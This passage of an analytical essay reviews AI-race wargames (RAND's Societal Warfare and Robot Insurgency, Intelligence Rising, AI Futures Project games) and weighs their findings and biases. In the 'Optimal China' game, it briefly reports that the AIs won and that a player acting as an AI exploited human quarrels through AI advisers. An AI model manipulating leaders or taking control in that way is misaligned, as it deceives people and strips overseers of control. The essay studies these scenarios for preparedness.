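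Players leaned towards more aggressive options because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. But they also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. These resemble the resilience measures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. A government that takes these steps first can delay the decision about China until it knows more, as long as they don't cause so much disruption that people panic.

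In the seven Societal Warfare games, which RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026, China really is the attacker. Its influence operations exploit American anger about unsafe AI and lost jobs, then escalate to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who were former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, struggled to tell genuine protest from foreign interference in time to respond. RAND concludes that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate.

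Uncertainty about who attacked a data centre is a serious problem for any peace that relies on threats against data centres. Under MAIM or MACD, a government is supposed to recognise an attack on its data centre as a response to something it did. If the attackers might be Chinese agents, angry workers or both, the government may not make that connection. It could also blame China for a fire that local protesters started. RAND recommends that the United States and its allies prepare to identify attackers jointly, which would at least make an accusation harder to dismiss as an American pretext.

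A RAND report also summarises 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. They covered five scenarios, including a surprise cyber crisis and the geopolitics of energy on the Korean Peninsula. The report is mainly about how institutions can cope when public trust, the economy or control of technology starts to break down, so it covers great-power war less.

Tsunami, another RAND game, is closer to the subject because it explores how leaders deal with one another while they bring AGI into their own societies under economic, military and cultural pressure (*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025). This usefully complements Intelligence Rising, which ends at about the time the most advanced AI arrives. A country that has AGI but hasn't yet worked out how to use it might be a tempting target, or might be too busy at home to threaten anyone.

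### Who proposes the deal

The AI Futures Project has kept running tabletop exercises since publishing "AI 2027". Someone who played in two of them has described how differently they went.

The first game was similar to Plan A. The American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and proposed an international pause. China was otherwise likely to lose the race, so it was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even its economic partners, such as Brazil, were afraid to oppose the United States by supporting it. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily.

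In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, while the other players behaved more realistically. China wanted to avoid both human extinction and American domination. But it had less compute and fewer allies, and nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not care about the risk of an AI takeover. The AIs won easily. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder.

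The two games show how much Plan A relies on its assumption about the American president, though they are far too few to prove that only the United States can make such a deal work. The player representing an AI system also found it easy to exploit human quarrels, because by that stage everyone important had AI advisers. A late negotiation might therefore fail even if both governments wanted it to succeed. The person who described the games was unsure whether real AIs would be so persuasive.

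During "Optimal China", missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan far more important. If Taiwan's factories add 5% to the world's stock of compute each month and strikes destroy 80% of that stock, a month's production adds 25% to what remains. A government that bombs data centres to prevent a war over AI might therefore make a war over Taiwan more attractive. Advocates of MAIM, who hope a strike could stay limited, need to consider what the two sides would fight over next.

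### What players tried, and when

Players turned first to measures they could take alone. They stole research, restricted access to chips, recruited scientists and tightened control over their own country's companies. These measures are quick and need no trust, but most alarm the rival. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that secret cyber capabilities were often more destabilising than a military build-up, which other teams could see.

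Players often began serious negotiations only in the last turn, when AGI was about to arrive, and usually failed to find terms that both governments could accept. Agreements signed in a hurry could collapse into cyberattacks or fighting minutes later. Companies also rushed to do safety research at the end, and some teams discovered only then that a rival had stolen their work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, although secret research was common.

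Limited attention may explain some of this. A team with two policy actions every two years has to choose between starting verification work and dealing with the latest problem. The American team also faced an election every second turn, and sometimes used its actions only to win it. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted existing agreements. Real governments can take more than two policy actions in two years, but a president's time is also limited.

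Gruetzemacher and colleagues report no game in which rivals set up a crisis line or deliberately put their data centres within each other's reach, as in MACD, though both mechanisms appear in the written scenarios. This doesn't show that players considered and rejected these ideas. A crisis line matters over hours or days, but each turn in these games covers two years. The RAND crises move at a more suitable speed, but in the three scenarios that involve China most directly, everyone plays an American adviser, so nobody can call Beijing and get another player's response.

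### How reliable the games are

The main differences between the games are in who took part and whether China could respond.

| Game | Sessions | Players | Who acts for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 2020–2024 | 43, of about four and a half hours | Students, AI researchers, think-tank and company staff | A team, usually of Western players |
| Two Moonshots | 6, of two hours | People in the role of US presidential advisers | The written scenario |
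| Robot Insurgency | 4, of two hours | 17 current or former US government officials and staff, 33 analysts | The written scenario |
| Societal Warfare | 7, of two hours | Former officials, law students, academics, RAND researchers | The written scenario |
| "Optimal China" | 1 | Invited players | A player |

None of these games is a good test of what Chinese leaders would do. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 in other countries and 8 online, with none in China. The Chinese teams tended to be more consistent and to care more about safety than the American teams, which made the facilitators more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. But the facilitators also found that many players were less comfortable playing China, and that even Americans had trouble switching from a president of one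 party to a president of the other. The Chinese teams may have been cautious simply because their players were worried Westerners playing a government with fewer elections.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their own influence on the findings. The same three people helped to design the game, ran it, chose which lessons to report and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they compared notes between games, so their impressions are not independent. Five of the games were at conferences of effective altruists, who are particularly concerned about AI risk.

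The rules also produce some of the findings. Companies in the game keep creating new problems unless governments act in advance, so governments unsurprisingly spend most games catching up. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to keep world politics recognisable throughout the game. Actual progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than to their expectations. This is some evidence for their technology tree, but not for their treatment of diplomacy, which nobody can check until a real crisis occurs.

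The biases don't all have the same effect, though. A facilitator who wants to warn people about AI, and players who already share the worry, should produce more caution than a real government would show. The players raced anyway, even in Paris, where the moderator strongly urged them to stop. Their failure to wait is therefore more convincing than it would be if they had been sceptics, although the rules may have pushed them towards racing by giving each team its own conditions for victory.

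The designers mostly defend the games as preparation. Girven describes the goal of the RAND series as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND argues that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they relate. It runs short sessions so that people with many kinds of experience can take part. Robot Insurgency succeeded as preparation because it exposed a choice between confronting China and cooperating with it that officials could plan for now. The moderator in Paris told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how quickly things can go wrong, which a game can give them even if it is a poor guide to how likely war is.

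Governments have run their own versions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that from 2022 officials met in the White House Situation Room to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. The participants came from the departments that would have handled a real crisis, so one of the main objections to the public games does not apply. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

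Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to design and run similar games, with players from other parts of the world. Changing one rule at a time would also help. For example, facilitators could give half the groups a working inspection system from the start and count how many groups of each kind went to war. With ten groups of each kind, seven wars without inspectors and three with them would be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. With twenty of each, chance would produce a gap as large as fourteen wars to six only about 3% of the time. That would take 40 games, and the three facilitators had already run slightly more than that by 2024.
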